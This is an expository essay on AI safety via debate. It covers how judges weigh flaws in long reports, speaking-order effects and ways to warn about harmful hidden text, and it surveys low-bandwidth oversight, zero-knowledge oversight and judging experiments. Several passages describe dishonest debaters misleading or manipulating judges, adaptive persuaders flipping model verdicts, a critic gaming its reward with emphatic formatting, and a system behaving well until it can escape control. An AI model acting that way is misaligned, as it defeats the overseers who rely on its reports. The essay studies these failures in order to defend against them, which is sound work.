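In the holiday example, "Alaska" is a poor answer only if somewhere else is better, and Bob shows this by naming Bali. Irving and colleagues point out that if the judge can rank any two destinations, a single reply is enough to find the best one. A debater who opens with any other destination loses to an opponent who names the best, so the only safe opening is the best destination, and the judge has to compare at most two.

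This works only if the debaters stick to their answers. If Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she loses, even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The debate also shouldn't stop as soon as the judge feels sure. A judge might feel sure about Bali until hearing that the passport won't arrive in time, then sure about Alaska until hearing about the expedited service.

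A rival report can do the same for quantitative easing. If it recommends selling over ten years, the judge learns that there is a slower option and can ask why the two reports differ. The debaters can then focus on that difference and ignore the many pages where the reports agree. But the judge can't quickly rank two reports of a hundred pages each, and one may have the better history while the other has the better advice. Also, if the debaters are copies of one model, both reports may contain the same false claim about past sales. Comparing the reports wouldn't expose that claim, and the challenger would have to attack a claim in its own report.

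### When a flaw is large enough to lose

Almost every long report contains an error. If an author gets each statement right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all 2,048 statements in a report are right is $0.999^{2048}$, or about 13%. A rule that rejects any report with a false statement would therefore reject 87% of this careful author's reports. Since the rival report would usually contain an error too, the verdict would depend on which debater found one first.

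Suppose page 12 of the report also gives the year of a bond sale as 2018 instead of 2017. Under Barnes and colleagues' question, the challenger seems to win, because the report is more accurate with the correction than without it. Their rules avoid this result by letting the answerer accept the correction and go on defending its advice, so it loses over the date only if it denies the mistake.

Conceding the false statement on page 64 weakens the answerer's case far more. Once the answerer accepts that central banks have never sold at the recommended pace without disruption, the report no longer supports its own advice. This suggests testing how much a flaw matters by replacing the false statement with the true one and asking whether a sensible reader would still follow the report's advice. Such a reader would still follow it with the date corrected, but not with the claim about the pace of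 sales corrected.

The debaters can argue about the result of this test as they would about any other claim. Barnes and colleagues allow objections to an argument's overall structure as well as to its parts, so the challenger can object that the advice doesn't follow once page 64 is corrected. The answerer might reply that page 70 supports the same advice with separate evidence, and the next round would be about page 70. Even correcting a date can matter. If the report puts a sale a month after a market panic, but it happened a month before, the correction raises the possibility that the sale caused the panic.

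A commenter on the write-up worried about judges rewarding a debater for being right about irrelevant points, and expected a debater caught in a mistake to argue that it was irrelevant. That defence is correct for a wrong date but dishonest for the mistake on page 64. The judge should therefore ask how the advice would change if the mistake were corrected, and not take either debater's word for how serious it is.

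In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics problems and dealt with this difficulty in two ways. The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct, so a slip in the reasoning didn't matter if the answer was right. They also tried telling the critic either to confirm correct solutions and criticise only *material* flaws, or to present the strongest evidence against the solution. A report's closest equivalent to a final answer is its recommendation. But people also use reports for their facts, and a judge who looked only at the recommendation would approve a report that gave good advice for bad reasons.

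All-or-nothing verdicts make petty objections more tempting. Barnes and colleagues note that a debater with a 10% chance of winning has a reason to raise any objection with a better chance than that. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where a player who is behind starts a large fight because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. They suggest that the judge could instead give one debater a score between −1 and 1, and the other the opposite score. A wrong date would then lower a debater's score slightly, and a wrong central estimate would lower it a lot. A desperate gamble that usually made things worse would also lower the debater's average score. But the judge's job would be harder, because the judge would have to decide how much better one side was.

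### Faults that no single passage shows

A report can mislead without a single false statement, for example by leaving out an episode in which a fast sale caused a panic. The challenger can't quote an omission, but it can describe the episode, give evidence that it happened, and claim that the report never mentions it. If that claim is false, the answerer can refute it by revealing just one sentence about the episode. If the answerer reveals nothing, the judge can reasonably conclude, without reading the report, that the episode isn't in it. The debaters then argue about whether the omission matters, using the same test as for a false statement.

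To challenge slanted selection, such as always choosing the optimistic estimate, a debater must make a claim about the whole pattern, which the answerer can dispute by halving. Framing is harder to deal with. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were each true but together led to the wrong answer. For example, a report on bond sales might cover only how much money they save the government and leave out their effect on markets. Honest debaters did better when they presented their own argument than when they could only attack such a framework. Barnes and colleagues' rules therefore require each debater to make a positive case and attack the other's.

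The 2020 revision added another question to every round, about which answer is better given everything both sides have said in that round. A debater who accepts each of its opponent's claims but rejects the impression they create can make that question the subject of the next round. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* considers a similar debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, and warns that it may be harder to judge than the original question. Irving and colleagues would have the judge punish misleading behaviour once the opponent has exposed it, even if this leaves the original question unanswered. This is a sensible way to discourage deception, but a central bank deciding how fast to sell would still need an answer.

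### Many weak pieces of evidence

Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by exposing a flaw in any one of its opponent's arguments. They worry that judges will find this rule unintuitive, and may go on believing an emotionally convincing argument after learning that another argument from the same debater was misleading. The rule keeps debates short, but it is unfair to a debater whose conclusion is supported by many weak pieces of evidence only when they are taken together.

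*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* analyses a simple case where the pieces are independent. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by some factor, or equivalently adds to the logarithm of the odds. Each debater presents its strongest pieces first and has room for only $N$ of them. If $R^{\uparrow}_N$ is the total strength of the evidence that one side had no room to present, and $R^{\downarrow}_N$ the same for the other side, the judge's final log-odds differ from the correct ones by

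$$R^{\uparrow}_N-R^{\downarrow}_N.$$

The error therefore depends only on what the debaters left unsaid.

Suppose the question is whether selling quickly is safe, and the judge starts with even odds. Two studies suggest it is safe, and each multiplies the odds of "safe" by 8. Ten weaker studies suggest it is dangerous, and each doubles the odds of "dangerous". Together, the studies give odds of 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1, that it is dangerous.

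| Studies each side may present | Factor for "safe" | Factor for "dangerous" | Judge's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 4 to 1, safe |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 16 to 1, safe |
| 4 | 64 | 16 | 4 to 1, safe |
| 6 | 64 | 64 | even |
| 10 | 64 | 1,024 | 16 to 1, dangerous |

When each debater presents two studies, the judge is as confident in the wrong answer as it should be in the right one, even though neither debater has said anything false.

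Irving and colleagues propose a summary that the opponent can challenge, which solves the problem in this example. The challenger says in one statement that ten independent studies each double the odds of danger, and the answerer can dispute the one it considers weakest. But if all ten studies use the same data, they may provide no more evidence than one study, so the odds should be multiplied by 2 instead of 1,024. A judge who doesn't understand why independence matters can't settle that dispute. Irving and colleagues fear that more complex arguments will need methods of reasoning that no judge knows, and that a debater may be unable to convince the judge they are sound.

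They also suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. If a debater presented a study as slight evidence, for example, the opponent could not discredit it by objecting that it proves little. But a win-or-lose verdict rewards exaggeration here too. Suppose a claim is 98% likely, and an honest debater gives that figure while a dishonest one gives 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the higher probability to the correct answer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

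The 2020 revision replaced wins with a score based on the logarithm of the two probabilities. The exaggerator now gains about 0.02 each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09. This removes the incentive to exaggerate as long as somebody can eventually check the claim. If the claim is a forecast about a financial crisis, the judge may have only an opinion to score it against. Irving and colleagues also expect people to find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and call for experiments before anyone relies on them.

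Neither remedy works well against a plausible but untypical sample, such as the simulation with hand-picked noise. For example, the report might show five years of calm bond prices after a fast sale, from a simulation run that the answerer picked out of thousands. Irving and colleagues suggest looking for a measure that behaves implausibly, though they doubt that one always exists. If the random shocks should help prices half the time but helped in 45 of the 60 months, the chance of a run at least that lucky is about 1 in 15,000, and the challenger can explain this to a judge. But a careful answerer could put the lucky shocks in the two or three months that mattered and leave the rest looking ordinary.

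If a computer runs the simulation, someone other than the answerer can choose the random numbers after the answerer has committed to the program. Irving and colleagues note that fixing the random numbers in the question solves the problem in theory, but they expect that real systems couldn't learn to debate a chaotic simulation this way. This approach also doesn't help with case studies or prose scenarios, which don't use random numbers.

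### When nobody can settle the question

Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows, or that a debate of the permitted length can't establish the answer. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and convinces the judge that the ignorance is justified. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare confidently. Bob beats her only if he names an advantage of Bali and she can't respond with an advantage of Alaska that the judge finds incomparable to it.

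They also describe a version that can be tested exactly, using a board game that may last longer than the debate. Alice says nobody can determine the outcome within 100 moves. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay her defeat. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown the question was answerable. Otherwise, Alice has shown that the outcome depends on longer lines of play.

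In the running example, the challenger's report might conclude that nobody knows whether the proposed pace is safe and therefore recommend selling slowly. The answerer can win only by showing that the evidence is enough to tell whether the pace is safe, and page 64 was supposed to provide that evidence. "Nobody knows" may also be the best available verdict when a long argument may contain a flaw that neither debater can find.

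If debaters can call a question unanswerable, they might do so every time. An economist can nearly always say that some other cause might explain the data, and debate is useless if the best strategy is to argue that people can never know anything for certain. Developers would notice if this happened often. Irving and colleagues point out that the opposite failure is harder to notice, where a debater confidently answers a question it should have called unanswerable and its opponent can't win by pointing this out.

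A debater can also use up the space in a debate and then complain that there isn't enough. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes distracting evidence, a fact that seems to refute an answer until the opponent adds another fact that explains it away. For example, the challenger could reveal that a statistics office withdrew the report's main data set, and the answerer would have to use a round to explain that the office reissued it a week later with the same figures. Some distractions take many rounds to explain away. Barnes and colleagues also worried that dishonest debaters could force a draw through delay and confusion.

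One way to limit this would be to let the debater who says the question is answerable choose which claim to pursue. The plea of ignorance would then succeed only if that debater's best line of argument ran out of space.

### Speaking first or last

Speaking order can also affect the verdict. A debater who speaks last can make bold claims that nobody has time to answer. In an extreme case, each new fact reverses the judge's opinion, and the last speaker always wins. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion at several points in a debate, because an opinion that is still changing sharply at the end is a sign that the debate isn't working.

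*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* uses the effect of speaking order as a warning that the judge may be wrong. Suppose that with the best arguments on both sides, the judge ends up 30% confident that fast sales are safe if the challenger speaks last, and 70% confident if the answerer does. Whatever the right figure is, at least one order leaves the judge 20 percentage points or more away from it. Finding no order effect is much less informative, since the judge in the example with twelve studies reaches the same wrong conclusion whoever speaks first.

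People may favour whichever side speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If every judge picked one of the two sides, they chose the first speaker 63% of the time when it was right and 59% when it was wrong, so speaking first mattered far more than being right. The gap in accuracy was wider in the 72 cases where the researchers had not planted a bias, with judges right 75% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second.

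In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, which used a weaker AI model as the judge, the second speaker, the critic, had the advantage. Without a word limit, the critic learned to write at length and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that the critic could adapt its attack to a solution that was already fixed and had to withstand whatever attack came. A long report that is fixed before it is challenged has the same disadvantage, since the challenger can search a hundred pages for the part that is easiest to attack.

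Brown-Cohen and Kenton see some merit in this imbalance towards the critic, because only the solution is used after training and it has to be very convincing to withstand the critic. They were less happy with how the critic won. It pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters to call flaws "catastrophic". Limiting each critique to at most 150 words restored the balance, but may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle flaws. When Kenton and colleagues made the judge weaker still, letting the solution's author reply to the critic made up for it. Elasky and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such rebuttals, perhaps because they hadn't trained their critics to win.

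Choosing the order at random is the simplest correction. It makes the contest fair on average, but any single verdict can still depend on the draw. Irving and colleagues propose three others:

- **Simultaneous statements.** Both debaters write each statement before seeing the other's, as in Barnes and colleagues' rules. Neither has the last word, but training may be noisier and harder.
- **Two debates.** Each debater goes first once, and the judge decides who did better overall. This doubles the reading. By the earlier estimate of 1,000 to 1,800 words per debate, the judge would read 2,000 to 3,600 words, and the upper figure is too much for ten minutes.
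- **A handicap.** In Go, the second player receives 6.5 extra points. A debate could do the same if judges gave scores, though Irving and colleagues don't know how best to ask for them.

Votes could provide such a score. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge model for eight separate verdicts on each debate and used the share of votes as the reward. If judges choose the first speaker about 61% of the time whether or not that speaker is right, the first speaker should need more than 61 votes out of 100 to win.

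## Warning the judge about harmful content

An answer can be harmful as well as wrong, and the judge has to find out that it is harmful without being harmed. Irving and colleagues claim, in only one sentence, that a debater can safely warn the judge of such harm while most of the answer stays hidden.

### The argument and its premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The answerer fixes its answer before the debate, and the judge sees little of it.
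2. The challenger can read the whole answer and recognises the harm.
3. A short warning and a small, authentic reveal are enough to make the harm clear, and are harmless themselves.
4. The judge can tell a true warning from a false one.
5. A debater who exposes harm wins.

If all five premises hold, the challenger can warn the judge and has a reason to, and training teaches answerers that harmful answers lose. The fifth premise assumes that the debaters would rather win than cooperate. It also assumes that the challenger's own report is free of the same harm, which may be false if the debaters are copies of one model.

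In the running example, the false sentence on page 64 might read: "Central banks have sold bonds at up to four percent of their holdings a month without causing any market disruption." The challenger reveals this sentence, which is 20 words out of 40,000, and adds a 29-word warning: "Page 64 overstates the fastest past sales about fivefold, so a bank that followed this advice would sell faster than any bank ever has and could start a panic." The judge checks the warning against the banks' published holdings, without seeing the rest of the answer.

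The argument works well here, but this is the easiest case. The judge could have read the whole report in an afternoon without harm, because the damage starts only when a central bank sells its bonds. Waiting for the verdict before acting on the report protects people, while hiding the text only saves the judge time.

### Harm from reading

Other answers can do harm as soon as somebody reads them. The text might manipulate the judge, for example into approving the report regardless of the evidence. It might also contain dangerous information, such as a working password for a central bank's trading system. In these cases, hiding the text matters much more, and revealing even a small part of it is riskier.

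| Source of harm | Does hiding the text prevent it? | What could a 20-word reveal do? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the advice | No, but waiting for the verdict does | Almost nothing |
| Manipulation of the reader | Yes | Probably little, if the text needs length to work |
| Dangerous information | Yes | Anything from nothing to the full harm |

A safe reveal may not convince the judge that a text is manipulative. If a chapter manipulates its reader gradually over ten pages, any 20 words of it will look harmless. The challenger then has to describe the pattern, for example by claiming that most of the chapter's paragraphs appeal to the reader's feelings and give no evidence. The answerer can dispute this claim, and the debaters can narrow the dispute to one paragraph.

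The risk of revealing dangerous information depends on how concentrated it is. One sentence from a fifty-page procedure reveals almost nothing, but one word can reveal an entire password. In that case, the challenger could reveal the sentence without the password. This requires a separate commitment to each word, which adds little overhead. A hash tree over 40,000 words has sixteen levels, compared with eleven for a tree over sentences. The judge must be able to see where words are missing, or a debater could reverse a sentence's meaning by leaving out "not".

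If the judge is a model trained to imitate a person, developers can also restore an earlier copy of it after each debate, so that it keeps nothing it has read. This removes most of the danger from a leaked password, provided the model can't pass the password on before then. It doesn't stop a manipulative text from changing the verdict. People also still have to judge some debates to give the model examples to imitate.

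### When the warning is false

A challenger can also raise a false alarm, so the answerer must be able to contest a warning. This is easy in a dispute about bond sales, because the answerer can reveal further evidence, say from page 70, and the judge can read it without risk.

Suppose the challenger says that page 80 contains a working password, and the answerer replies that the password is an invented example. An honest answerer would offer to show the whole page, but so would a malicious one, because it wants the judge to see it. The judge has to decide whether to look before knowing which debater is telling the truth. Refusing would prevent an honest answerer from clearing itself, but agreeing would let a malicious one show the judge the password. Usually, a debater who declines to reveal a passage concedes the point, but here that rule would push the debaters towards revealing dangerous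 material.

Even a fairly accurate judge would uphold many false warnings if harmful reports were rare. Suppose one report in a hundred is harmful, challengers warn about every report, and the judge upholds 95% of true warnings and 5% of false ones. Out of 10,000 reports, the judge upholds 95 true warnings and 495 false ones, so about five in six upheld warnings are false. Losing 495 good reports may be acceptable if it means catching 95 harmful ones, but training would also reward challengers for giving false warnings. The main deterrent is that a challenger loses the debate if its warning fails, but this does little to deter a challenger that would lose anyway.

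*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) has one language model attack a chatbot's reply as harmful and another defend it, both using extracts from written safety policies. The attacker looks for policy breaches and plausible ways the reply could lead to real-world harm. The defender may argue that an exemption applies, that the harm would be hard to bring about, or that the information is available through legitimate channels. A judge model then scores the breach and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each, and a total of 5 or 6 counts as unsafe.

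With Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, in these roles, debate reached the right verdict 86% of the time on average over eight sets of replies. A single copy of the model, reasoning about each reply on its own, also scored 86%. Debate did slightly better on a set designed to catch false alarms (98% against 96%) but worse on another (63% against 72%). Each set had 180 replies, so these gaps are about 4 and 16 replies. The result is only weak evidence against warnings in debate, because nobody had trained the debaters to win and the replies were ordinary chatbot answers, not long hidden documents. The two scores are still a useful model for a warning about a long report. The challenger should state both what is wrong with the passage and how it would lead to harm, since the answerer can often dispute the second point without showing the passage.

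### Limits on every statement

Even if the report is hidden, a malicious answerer can show the judge harmful content from it, because the 2018 rules let either debater reveal parts of either answer. Forbidding the answerer from revealing text would hurt honest answerers, who sometimes need to reveal a definition or further evidence. It also wouldn't help much, because a malicious answerer could still put harmful content in its arguments. Protecting the judge therefore requires limits on everything a debater shows the judge, including reveals.

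Under Barnes and colleagues' character limits, an answerer could show the judge about 900 words over eleven rounds, not counting quotations. That is roughly 2% of the report's length. But the answerer can tailor those words to the dispute and to the judge's apparent doubts, whereas it wrote the report before it knew what the dispute would be about.

Irving and colleagues think a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to talk a person into doing something dangerous, but probably not with one short sentence. If every statement is short, an attempt has to run over many statements, and the opponent can win by pointing it out before it succeeds. For example, if an attempt takes ten statements and the opponent has an even chance of noticing it after each of the first nine, the chance that it goes unnoticed until the tenth is 1 in 512. That figure is correct only if the nine chances are independent,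 but an opponent who misses the attempt once will probably miss it again for the same reason.

Developers might also notice the first successes and stop the training. One sign would be that a debater begins to win every debate in which it speaks first. Irving and colleagues admit that this doesn't cover a system that behaves well until its first success would be enough to free it from control.

They also describe a difficulty that they find hard to resolve. Developers are safer if the debaters stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a sudden, large turn to dishonesty. But if the system is safe only because no debater has yet tried to manipulate the judge, debate probably can't correct such a turn when it happens.

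The number of statements matters as well as their length. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested how easily nine language models changed their verdicts on questions such as whether a text was unsafe or toxic. Another model argued against each verdict and adapted its argument to the judge's replies. The judges kept about 80% of their verdicts after the first message, but only about half after ten. A mild scripted challenge, repeated ten times, had little further effect after the second time, so the danger seems to come from persuaders that adapt. Where the researchers knew the right answer, judges switched from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right.

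These figures probably overstate the danger in a debate. The researchers picked items that judges were likely to find uncertain, the models are no longer the most capable, and nobody argued for the original verdict. If most of the first verdicts were right, a persuader who always argued for the opposite was also bound to do more harm than good. The study tested no human judges either. Still, the results are a reason to keep debates short and to be careful about replacing people with models. The best simple predictor of an unstable verdict was disagreement among the models before anyone tried to persuade them, so an easy precaution would be for developers to ask several judges about a warning separately and hold back the report if they disagree.

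Honest debaters in Barnes and colleagues' experiments couldn't be precise in 250 characters, and a warning about a subtle harm may need more room than a warning about a wrong number. If debaters need extra rounds because their statements are short, each extra round also helps an adaptive persuader.

### An overseer who sees very little

Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, went much further with the idea of limiting what a person sees. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* is about amplification, a related method in which many copies of a person or model answer a large question by splitting it into small ones. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes one of the copies stop cooperating. Adding more copies doesn't help, because an argument that persuades one copy of a person will persuade ten.

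He proposes splitting every question into pieces simpler than the simplest possible attack, so that nobody in the group ever sees an attack. This is often called *low-bandwidth oversight* because each person receives so little information.

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how many random draws from a suitable distribution it would take to produce that question. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that $10^8$ random questions contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of $10^{30}$, and unsure in between. The lower number is small enough to test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds can try about 200,000 a year, and ten people can try two million. Christiano suspects that people searching deliberately would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a year's work by ten people could be equivalent to testing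 20 million to two billion random questions.

To compare these numbers with the reveal from page 64, we can assume that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so that $10^8$ possibilities correspond to a phrase of about five words and $10^{30}$ to a sentence of about twenty. A 20-word reveal would then be at the level Christiano considers pretty unsafe, and the full record of an eleven-round debate, at about 1,800 words, would far exceed it. Christiano's two numbers are guesses, and he expects somebody to find a better definition of complexity, but they show how much weaker the 2018 limit is. Irving and colleagues rely on an opponent to interrupt an attack that takes many statements, while Christiano wants nobody to see enough text for an attack.

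The stricter limit makes the group much less capable. In Christiano's example, if no translator may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough splitting the group may only be able to look words up in a dictionary. He is willing to accept this as long as the group can still solve hard problems by using outside expertise safely, but he leaves open whether it can.

A judge of long reports would lose ability in the same way. Models make mistakes when they read a clause without the definitions it depends on, and a judge limited to five words couldn't read the sentence on page 64 or a definition from page 5. One compromise is to give each round of a debate to a different judge, who sees only the claim in dispute and the definitions it needs, so that no judge reads more than a few hundred words. But Barnes and colleagues' judges often couldn't understand the last claim without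 the earlier rounds, so the debaters would have to restate it in full.

### Verifying what the judge can't see

The judge could avoid the risk altogether if the challenger could prove what a passage contains without showing it. Cryptographers call a proof *zero-knowledge* if it convinces the checker that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) examines whether such proofs are possible for AI outputs that depend on an outside judgment or measurement.

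They are concerned with confidential data. In one example, an employer needs to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgment of medical records that the employer shouldn't see. In another, a company wants evidence that a new drug molecule has certain properties before its designers disclose the structure. A laboratory can test this only if it receives the molecule.

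Chiesa and colleagues prove that for some claims of this kind no zero-knowledge proof exists. Any method that reliably tells true claims from false ones lets the checker learn the hidden material, even if the checker is allowed to spend much longer on the problem than the original computation took. Their proof uses a table of random zeros and ones, with $2^m$ labeled rows and $m$ columns. The claim is that some row is all zeros, and the hidden material is that row's label. Anyone may look up an entry, but they must name its row.

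In the drug example, each row is a molecule, each column is a test, and a zero means that the molecule passed. When $m=3$, there are eight molecules and three tests, and one could simply try them all. When $m=100$, there are about $10^{30}$ molecules. Each has a chance of $2^{-100}$ of passing every test, so nobody will find one that does by searching. The chance that no such molecule exists is

$$\left(1-2^{-m}\right)^{2^m}\approx 0.37,$$

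so the claim is false often enough that the checker can't just assume it is true.

The proof compares two situations:

1. In the first, the claim is true. An honest prover knows an all-zero row and follows the protocol, and the checker should accept.
2. In the second, no row is all zeros. A cheat picks a row at random and runs the honest prover's program, but pretends that every entry in that row is zero. The checker should reject.
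3. The program has no way to notice the pretence, so the cheat sends exactly the messages that an honest prover would send if the row really were all zeros.
4. The two tables differ only in that row. A checker who never looks at the row receives the same messages and sees the same entries in both situations, so it reaches the same verdict in both, and one of the verdicts is wrong.
5. A reliable checker must therefore look up an entry in the row. To do that it has to know the row's label, which is the secret.

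Debate has the same problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only one debater knows it, the judge and the other debater can be treated as a single checker, and the same proof shows that together they learn the secret. A debate about a long report is the first case, since the challenger has to read the report to find the harm in it.

Chiesa and colleagues discuss only confidential data, so applying the theorem to harmful content is an inference. The inference seems reasonable for dangerous information. A password resembles a row of the table in that the only way to test it is to enter it, which requires having it. The theorem applies less to manipulation, where the harm comes from reading a text rather than learning a secret. It also shows only that some claims can't be checked in private, not that most can't. The judge can uphold the warning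 about page 64 without seeing anything harmful.

The obstacle disappears if whoever answers the outside question, such as the physician or the laboratory, digitally signs both the question and the answer. Anyone can then check that an answer is genuine without asking the question again. Giving the signed record to the judge would still reveal the questions, and therefore the secret, so the prover keeps the record. It instead gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds such a record, that every signature in it is valid, and that the answers lead to the claimed result. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every computation that relies on an outside source, with a short check at the end. The method requires the same kind of hash function as a hash tree.

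To warn the judge about the password on page 80, the challenger might first send it to the bank's security officer, who tests it and signs the result. The challenger would then prove to the judge that it holds a signed confirmation, and that the confirmed password is the word at a certain place in the committed report. The judge could uphold the warning without seeing the password. A false warning would fail because the officer wouldn't sign a confirmation.

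The method depends heavily on the signer, who sees every question and must sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. This works well for medical records and for a password, which the bank's security officer could safely know, but poorly for a manipulative text, because the signer has to read the text to judge it and is then the one at risk. Chiesa and colleagues also present signatures as an alternative to debate, since they need no honest opponent. But the computation has to be written down exactly, and nobody has done that for judging a policy report.

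### Side effects of a correct debate

A judge who reaches the right verdict may also form other beliefs from the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can correctly show that it is, while choosing evidence so that the judge also blames the damage on neglected maintenance. Nobody asked about the cause, so an opponent has no reason to dispute that explanation.

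Information can leak this way even when nobody intends it. Suppose a long list has four correct entries, one in the first half and three in the second, and a program picks entries at random until it finds a correct one. Its answer is always right, but three times out of four it comes from the second half. A reader can therefore infer which half probably has more correct entries, which wasn't part of the question.

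The paper's partial remedy is to let the challenger object not only to single statements but also to a pattern in which its opponent's statements lean the same way over many rounds, even if each was accurate enough to pass. In the paper's model, an honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this rule when its claim is true, while a debater whose lean is large enough to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The smallest detectable lean shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds examined, so catching a lean one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many rounds, and the judge has to do the extra checking. The guarantee covers only the form of leakage that the paper analyses, and it is hard to apply to prose because the model measures lean by comparing numerical estimates with repeated answers from an outside source.

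The answer itself can have side effects too. Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, consider tasks with many acceptable solutions, such as writing code or giving research advice. A misaligned system could choose among these solutions to serve its own purpose without making any single answer look worse. For example, a system writing a report on quantitative easing might recommend a safe pace of bond sales but also have to choose whether the central bank sells ten-year or thirty-year bonds first. If the two are equally good for the bank, the system could always choose the one that benefits a particular investor. Every statement in the report could be true, so the challenger would have no false claim to reveal.

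Hilton and colleagues give the example of an AI adviser that suggests sound experiments but systematically leaves out things the researchers have overlooked. A commenter replied that debate can handle this case, because a rival answer that mentioned the omission would be better and the judge could see why. The commenter thought a harder case was an answer that scores as well as possible on everything people can check and still serves a hidden purpose. A challenger can expose it only if the judge can recognise the problem once someone explains it.

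Hilton and colleagues suggest making the choice unpredictable, with a different game between the answerer and the challenger:

1. The challenger secretly picks a category of answers and labels it harmful.
2. The answerer gives an answer without knowing the category.
3. If the answer falls outside the category, the answerer wins.
4. If it falls inside, the challenger wins only if it can produce an answer of similar quality that falls outside.

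An answerer who always gives the same report loses, because the challenger can label exactly that report harmful and offer another that is just as good. If there are 1,000 equally good reports, the answerer's best strategy is to choose one at random, so that the challenger has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it. Hilton and colleagues then assume that every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality near it, which implies that at least half of the randomly chosen answers are harmless.

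Warning the judge about half of the bad reports is far from enough if a single one can start a financial crisis. Hilton and colleagues intend the method for *low-stakes* tasks, where no single failure is catastrophic and the danger comes from many small choices that serve the same purpose. If a hidden plan needed ten reports to lean the same way, and each did so independently with probability one half, the plan would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten.

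The commenter's more basic objection was that the game could make a harmless system worse. A challenger can label harmless answers "harmful" just as easily as the reverse, which would push a system that always behaved well into behaving badly half the time. The reply was that challengers would do better with narrow categories, most of which have nothing to do with safety. The commenter preferred to penalise a system for departing from what a careful person would have written. This penalty targets bad behaviour more directly, but it needs a lot of human writing and could hold the system back where it is more capable than people.

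Neither side had experimental results to settle the matter. The reply to another comment proposed training a model to write code with security flaws, then training it further on the game to see whether the flaws become as rare as they were before.

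## Testing whether judges reach the right verdict

To test whether judges get debates right, researchers need questions whose answers they already know. They usually give the debaters information the judge lacks, most often a text that only the debaters may read, and assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Then they count how often the judge picks the correct answer and compare that with the judge's accuracy without help and with help from a single adviser.

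In the single-adviser version, called *consultancy*, one expert (the consultant) argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. In most versions, the judge may ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge. Consultancy is a pessimistic model of that situation, because an ordinary assistant isn't told to defend a wrong answer half the time.

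Most of these experiments hide a source text from the judge and ask for a short answer, often one of two options. Like the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, they test whether a judge can decide correctly from fragments that two opponents pick. They test long answers only indirectly, because they don't show whether a challenger can find a fault in a hundred pages or whether a judge can tell a serious fault from a trivial one.

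### Physics puzzles

Barnes and colleagues began their 2019 work at OpenAI with debaters who exchanged free text, up to 350 characters at a time. They planned to show the transcripts to paid online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading one explanation that might be right or wrong. The workers tended to rush, so the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when judges spent about an hour on them.

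Barnes and colleagues then replaced the statistical comparison with a target, which was for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The team reasoned that if honesty has the systematic advantage the theory predicts, that advantage should be obvious, not just a small gain over a baseline. They became convinced that free-form debate would miss the target because dishonest debaters could dodge questions too easily, so they switched to rules that narrow the debate to one objection at a time.

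Finding good questions was also hard. For a puzzle about slinkies, the team could confirm from videos what happens but couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. For several other questions, they noticed a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer while building the dishonest argument. This second problem will probably be common when debate is tested on policy reports.

### Hidden stories

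Michael and colleagues got the first clearly positive result with people in both roles. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, and used science-fiction stories so that judges couldn't rely on what they already knew. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability $p$ after $t$ extra rounds scored

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t.$$

An extra round therefore paid for itself only if it raised that probability enough, for example from 80% to about 83%.

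Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilled consultant would presumably obscure it better. The largest cause of mistakes in debates was an honest debater missing something, which should happen less often with more skilled debaters. A third of the mistakes in debates came from judges who ended the debate too early, either after one round or just after changing their minds, before anyone could challenge their reasoning.

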